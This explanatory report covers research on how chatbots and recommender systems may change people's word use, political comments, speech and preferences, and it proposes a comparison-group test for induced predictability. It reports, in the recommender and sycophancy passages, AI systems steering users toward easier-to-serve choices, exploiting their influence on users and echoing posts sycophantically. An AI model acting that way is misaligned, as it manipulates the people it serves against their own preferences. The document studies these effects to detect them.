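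Next he checked whether the top 20 words in each language had become more common in real news. Their frequency rose by 15% on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while the frequency of words that the model and people used about equally often fell by 4.5%. The increase was 71% in German and 25.5% in English. In eight languages the top 20 words became less common, falling by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese.

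Juzek makes no strong causal claim, and the data would not support one. The sentences in the collection are shuffled, with no record of which outlet published them, so he couldn't check whether the mix of outlets had changed. The English list includes "revolutionize", "streamline" and "personalize", which are common in business news and press releases. If the later years contained more of that material, these words would become more common even if no journalist used a chatbot. It would be a strange coincidence for this to happen in most of the 34 languages, though, so AI probably contributed to the shift.

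These changes in word use may not make writers more alike. Juzek points out that the languages are not necessarily becoming more similar overall. Also, 20 words are a tiny part of any vocabulary. Chatbots differ in which words they tend to use, too. The word rankings from GPT-4.1-mini and a Gemini model had a correlation of only 0.46, so people who use different products might pick up different words.

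### Political comments that moved apart

Comments on Reddit's largest political forum seem to have become less alike in their political slant. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, scored millions of comments by how closely their wording matched that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments also became less hostile over the same period.

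The shift was concentrated among people who commented rarely, and their comments also showed the clearest signs of AI help. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which made replies to political allies more partisan and, to a lesser extent, replies to opponents milder. Wang and colleagues compare the pattern to sycophancy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposing leanings closer together despite its sycophancy. But those people made the final choice themselves, while on Reddit the chatbot may have written the comment.

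Here too, people's writing may have changed without their views changing. Someone who asks a chatbot for a reply to a liberal post may publish something more liberal than she would have written, and still vote as before. Length is another concern, as it was in Fengming Liu's withdrawn study of Reddit. The less active users' comments became longer, and a longer comment has more room for partisan phrases, which could raise its score. The scores also don't measure whether people on the same side became more alike.

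The fall in hostility is more likely to reflect a change in people, because it appeared even among comments the researchers classified as human-written. Users may have adopted the calmer tone they saw around them. But the classification may have missed some AI-written comments, or the forum's moderators may have become stricter.

### Unscripted speech

Speech is the best place to look for a change in people, since nobody can paste a chatbot's sentence into a live conversation. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, recorded before and after 2022. It looked for words that chatbots are known to overuse and that had become much more common in writing since ChatGPT's release. Twenty of these words occurred in the podcasts. Their use rose moderately overall, while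 the use of their synonyms hardly changed. "Surpass" went from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but "crucial" and "realm" became less common.

The researchers took equal numbers of episodes of each podcast from the two periods, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the problem of different speakers, because guests change and episodes vary in length. The Lex Fridman podcast supplied about 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% afterwards, so the vocabulary of its host and guests counted for more in the second period.

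In an updated version of *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, which they selected with software that recognizes unscripted speech with about 90% accuracy. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a synthetic control, a combination of other words whose combined use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release. They used the control's later course to estimate how use of the word would have changed without ChatGPT.

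Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common than its control in science and technology podcasts (95% interval 22% to 63%). It was about 30% more common in business and education podcasts and slightly less common in sports podcasts. This pattern fits an effect of exposure to chatbots if people who talk about technology or business use them more than people who talk about sport. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. When the researchers repeated the analysis for 28 earlier dates, as if ChatGPT had come out then, they found no such rise.

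The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and later fell below the control, by 35% in a sample covering all subjects. Kosch and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in CHI papers, from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and 0.06 in 2026. They suspect that newer models stopped producing the word. That could explain a return to the old level, but it is unlikely to explain a fall below it in speech. Some speakers probably learned that "delve" sounds like a chatbot and began avoiding it. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common in podcasts.

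Yakura and colleagues also tested the effect directly by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two possible words, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. The chatbot's word choices therefore carried over into unaided speech, though the experiment tested this only over a few minutes. People also pick up words from human partners, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots influence word choice more than people do.

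Together, the podcasts and the experiment make it likely that chatbots have changed how some people talk. The influence may be indirect, since a speaker who has never used a chatbot could pick up "showcase" from colleagues who use one. The measured changes are also small in absolute terms. In the podcasts that Anderson, Galpin and Juzek studied, "delve" rose from about three uses per million words to four.

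A new word can make speakers less alike while it is spreading. Suppose everyone says either "explore" or "delve", and 10% say "delve". Two speakers chosen at random will use the same word 82% of the time. If the share of "delve" rises to 50%, they will use the same word only half the time, and they will become more alike again only if the share keeps rising. Neither podcast study measured how similar speakers are to one another. Researchers could measure this using hosts who recorded for years both before and after 2022, by comparing each host's unscripted speech with other hosts' and with their own earlier speech.

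## How induced predictability could be detected as a warning sign

Companies usually judge a recommender or chatbot by engagement, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. Engagement rises when a service finds what people like, but also when it moves them towards things that are easier to supply. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender with the highest engagement gave users items that had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. A developer or regulator who saw only the engagement figures would have rated it the best.

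Predictability is worth watching because, as Russell argues, companies have a reason to increase it. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) makes a related economic argument. A firm with little power to change its users can do no better than serve them as they are, while a firm with a lot of this power can gain by steering them towards more profitable behaviour. In the paper's model, monopolies have the most of this power, personalization increases it, and competition reduces it.

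### Why rising accuracy is not enough

A platform's predictions can improve even if it has no influence on anyone. Its engineers build better models, its users' tastes settle with age, and it collects more data about each person. Suppose a listener always picks jazz 60% of the time and metal 40%, and the software guesses whichever genre she has played more often. After three plays, metal will sometimes be ahead, and the software's next guess will be right about 53% of the time. After 101 plays, that figure is almost 60%, although her taste hasn't changed.

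### A test with a comparison group

To measure the system's own contribution, a company would have to hold these other causes constant. It could do so in five steps:

1. Choose some users at random to receive suggestions that don't depend on their behaviour, such as random items. Everyone else keeps the normal service.
2. Just before the change, and again a year later, show people in both groups the same number of short lists drawn at random from the whole catalogue, and record what they pick.
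3. For each group and each period, train a new predictor of the same design on equal numbers of people and of these choices.
4. Measure how often each predictor correctly guesses choices it did not see in training.
5. Subtract the change in the comparison group from the change among normal users.

Here is an invented example. Accuracy rises from 40% to 50% among normal users and from 40% to 44% in the comparison group. The induced change is

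(50 − 40) − (44 − 40) = 6 percentage points

Something that affected both groups, such as tastes becoming more settled, probably caused the other four points. Better software or longer histories can't explain the six points, because all four predictors have the same design and use the same amount of data.

The random lists are needed because choices from a normal feed partly reflect what the feed contains. Platforms can collect choices from random lists without replacing the whole feed. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses KuaiRand, a public set of anonymized logs from a platform that inserted random items among its normal recommendations. These insertions don't provide a comparison group, because the same users also get the normal feed.

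The groups don't have to be very large. If individual changes in accuracy have a standard deviation of 20 points, the estimate of 6 points would have a 95% interval from about 4 to 8 with 1,000 users in each group, and from just above 0 to almost 12 with 100 users in each.

A second predictor could show whether people are also becoming more alike. It would use the choices of other group members but no data about the person whose choice it is predicting. If its accuracy rises among normal users but not in the comparison group, the normal users' choices are converging. If only the personal predictor improves, people are settling into separate habits, as Ana and Ben did with jazz and metal.

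People who leave the service could distort the result. Listeners with unusual tastes might cancel if they got random suggestions, which would make the comparison group look more predictable than it should. The company should invite everyone from the original groups to the final round, including people who have left.

### The same test for a chatbot

A comparison group is harder to form for a chatbot, because people who lose access to one can use another. A company could instead remind a randomly chosen half of its customers to use the chatbot. Suppose 70% of the people who get reminders use it regularly, compared with 30% of the rest, and predictability rises by two points more in the reminded half. The reminders changed the habits of 40% of the people who got them, so regular use raised those people's predictability by about 2 / 0.4, or five points. This assumes that the reminders affect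 people only by getting them to use the chatbot.

Every few months, people in both groups would do short tasks without help, such as proposing a way to settle a quarrel between neighbours. Everyone would get the same new questions each time. Researchers could measure how well a model trained on a person's earlier unaided answers predicts her new ones, and how similar different people's answers are. For each measure, they would subtract the change in the other group from the change in the reminded group.

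Answers would have to be of similar length, for the reasons Liu and Shu found on Reddit. People would also have to answer aloud or under supervision, because some would otherwise ask a chatbot. The study that gave students ChatGPT for five days was a small version of this test, with 61 participants.

### Measures that researchers have proposed

Carroll and colleagues' comparison with users' natural preference shift is closely related to the comparison-group test, but it relies on a model that assumes a rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers note that predicting and comparing behaviour alone would avoid this assumption, but would reveal nothing about the preferences behind it. The comparison-group test has the same limitation.

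Hardt and colleagues propose measuring a firm's performative power, its ability to change the people who use its service. This requires estimating how far each action the firm could take, such as changing its ranking, would move the average user's data. The largest estimate is the firm's power. If reordering a playlist would change the average listener's share of jazz by four points and removing the playlist would change it by ten, the firm's power over that share is at least ten points. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that the measure can assess what a platform could do or what it has already done.

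Outsiders can estimate a lower bound for this power from sharp breaks in how a platform displays content, for example by comparing items that just made the first page with items that just missed it. The estimate could help a regulator decide which companies to test first, though it doesn't show whether anyone has become more predictable.

#### Barrier to exit

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, proposed a measure called barrier to exit, meant to approximate how much effort a person must make before a recommender detects that her preferences have changed. They were concerned that old data may keep defining people who are going through a divorce, a career change or a gender transition.

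In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) applied the measure to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. For each reader and category, he added up the ratings in each period, weighted by how well each book fitted the category. The score's normal range was its average over recent periods, plus or minus two standard deviations. A reader's preference counts as changed when her score goes from above this range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of her scores in between. For example, if her score for thrillers starts above the range and passes through 9, 7 and 4 before dropping below it, her barrier is 20. If she had dropped below it straight after the 9, her barrier would be 9.

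Only about 51,000 of the dataset's roughly 15 million users had changed preferences in this sense. Among these users, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years, after adjustment for how many ratings they gave. Rystrøm concludes that it became harder for them to change their preferences.

The growth is weak evidence about Amazon's recommender, because the calculation uses only ratings, not data on what Amazon recommended. The barrier would also grow if readers lost interest in thrillers more gradually for any other reason. There was no comparison group, and the early years have few observations. The measure also covers only people who did change, so if a recommender kept everyone reading thrillers forever, there would be no barrier to measure. Rystrøm acknowledges that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

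Testing the recommender with artificial accounts would be more direct. An account could play jazz 200 times and then switch to metal, while researchers count how many more plays it takes before half the suggestions are metal. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a related method, in which AI-run accounts behave identically but differ in details such as declared age, so that researchers can see how those details affect the platform's response. Artificial accounts can show how quickly a platform adapts to a new taste, but researchers can only learn whether the platform changes people's tastes by running an experiment with people.

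#### Comparison with deliberative polls

When opinions change, we may also want to know whether the change is acceptable. Hewitt and colleagues use deliberative polls as a standard, because people in those polls change their minds after hearing balanced information and opposing views. A chatbot that moved opinions in a very different direction from these polls would be worth investigating.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest investigating large differences between chatbots and the polls case by case, and say that differences that benefit the chatbot's maker may be especially concerning. They don't recommend training chatbots to match the polls, because a chatbot could produce the same shift by other means, or give people better information than the poll did. The standard also requires recent polls, so the researchers left out immigration, where the relevant information had changed since the last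 poll.

### What companies and regulators do now

The closest published example of the comparison-group test comes from Twitter, which kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed when it introduced personalized timelines in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the personalized feed. It measured how many people saw politicians' posts and found that in six of seven countries, personalization amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one.

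*Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) also analysed Twitter control groups, including users who never received the algorithmic timeline or algorithmic notifications. The outcome was minutes spent on the platform. Twitter could have used such groups to test whether personalization made people's choices easier to predict, but neither paper reports such a test. Companies may run such tests privately, since they don't publish most of their experiments.

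European law makes outside tests more feasible. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess how their recommenders contribute to certain risks to society, and to take effective measures against those risks. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that a company's assessment may contain little evidence about effects on users. In its 2025 report, TikTok measured its user controls by how many people used them, not by whether they worked. The company also has software that spaces out similar videos that follow its rules but may do harm when people see many of them. TikTok cited removals of videos that broke the rules as evidence that its measures reduced risk, but those removals can't show whether the spacing works.

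In November 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators examined internal documents and about 20,000 videos, and kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not game them. Officials said this was EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok can still contest the finding. The case is about repeated exposure and mental health, so it doesn't establish that users became more predictable.

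Researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data since new access rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists examples of data that approved researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, the data behind their recommendations, and the results of experiments on new features. If a platform already had a suitable control group, these data might be enough to look for induced changes.

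Researchers can't use the access rules to make a platform set up a control group, because the rules cover only data that the platform holds, and a company can object to a request on the grounds that the data don't exist. Researchers must also show that their project concerns one of the risks the law covers, and predictability alone may not qualify. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes further legal, technical and organizational barriers. Article 40 of the act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also lets regulators require a platform to explain how it tests its recommender. They could start by asking whether the platform keeps an unpersonalized group and what it measures there.

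### Objections to the test

Showing people random recommendations doesn't reveal how they would behave without a recommender. In Jiang and colleagues' model, even random recommendations eventually push people's interests to extremes. A chronological feed isn't neutral either. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) points out that a platform's algorithm influences which accounts people follow, and therefore whose posts appear in the chronological feed.

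People in the comparison group also have contact with people who use the normal service. On Twitter, they saw posts that users with personalized feeds had shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to shrink the difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the effect of personalization. In the invented example, the platform may likewise have caused part of the four-point rise in the comparison group.

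Several comparison groups would make the result easier to interpret. If the induced change is six points compared with random suggestions but two compared with a shared list of popular items, then the popular list would have produced four of the six points by itself, and personalization adds the other two.

Withholding something useful from a comparison group can also do harm. An internal document that Bloomberg reported on in August 2026 shows that TikTok withheld protection against repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of users. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the purpose was to measure engagement. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that the group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about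 sadness and suicide. In a separate lawsuit, New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of users, including children, safety tools that did not work (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*).

A test of predictability replaces personalized suggestions and can leave every safety feature in place. It could be limited to adults who agree to take part, and a few thousand would be enough to estimate the average effect. Rare effects are harder to study. If 2% of users are especially vulnerable, each group would need 50,000 people to include 1,000 of them, and researchers would have to decide whether the knowledge was worth giving that many people a worse service.

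Some people also want to be predictable. The six points could come entirely from listeners who have found a genre they love. The company could show people how varied their choices used to be and ask whether they miss that, or offer a setting that restores a wider range and see who keeps it on. The results would help but wouldn't be conclusive, because someone whose preferences have changed will judge the change by the new ones.

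Finally, a company could use the test to make people more predictable by running it on each new feature and keeping the ones that raise the score. Something similar has happened with engagement and ranking. Huszár and colleagues report that Twitter used differences between its two groups to improve the personalized feed. Giving the results to an outside auditor would not prevent this, because the company would still have the data. But if nobody ran such a test, a company trying to raise engagement could make its users more predictable without anyone knowing.

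A company could meet a legal limit on induced predictability by making its everyday suggestions erratic. People's clicks would then be harder to guess, even though their tastes were as narrow as before. Testing people on random lists would make it harder to evade the limit this way.

### What a rise would justify

A clear rise in induced predictability would justify an investigation, but it would not show that a company had manipulated anyone. Investigators could first repeat the test with a different type of predictor and check whether the rise was spread across all users or came from a few. They could then give some of the normal users random suggestions for a month and test them again. If the six points disappeared, the effect depended on the feed. If they remained, people's preferences or habits had probably changed.

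To test whether the system gains by changing people, the company could train a second recommender that counts only the next click and randomly assign users to one of the two versions. If predictability rose only with the version that plans ahead, and that version traded early clicks for more clicks later, the evidence for manipulation would be much stronger. If predictability rose equally with both, it would more likely be a side effect. However, Krueger and colleagues showed that some training methods let even short-sighted systems exploit their influence on users.

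Even if users did not become more predictable, the company could still have influenced them. A recommender that moved every jazz lover to metal could leave them just as predictable as before. Investigators would also have to compare what the two groups chose or believed.
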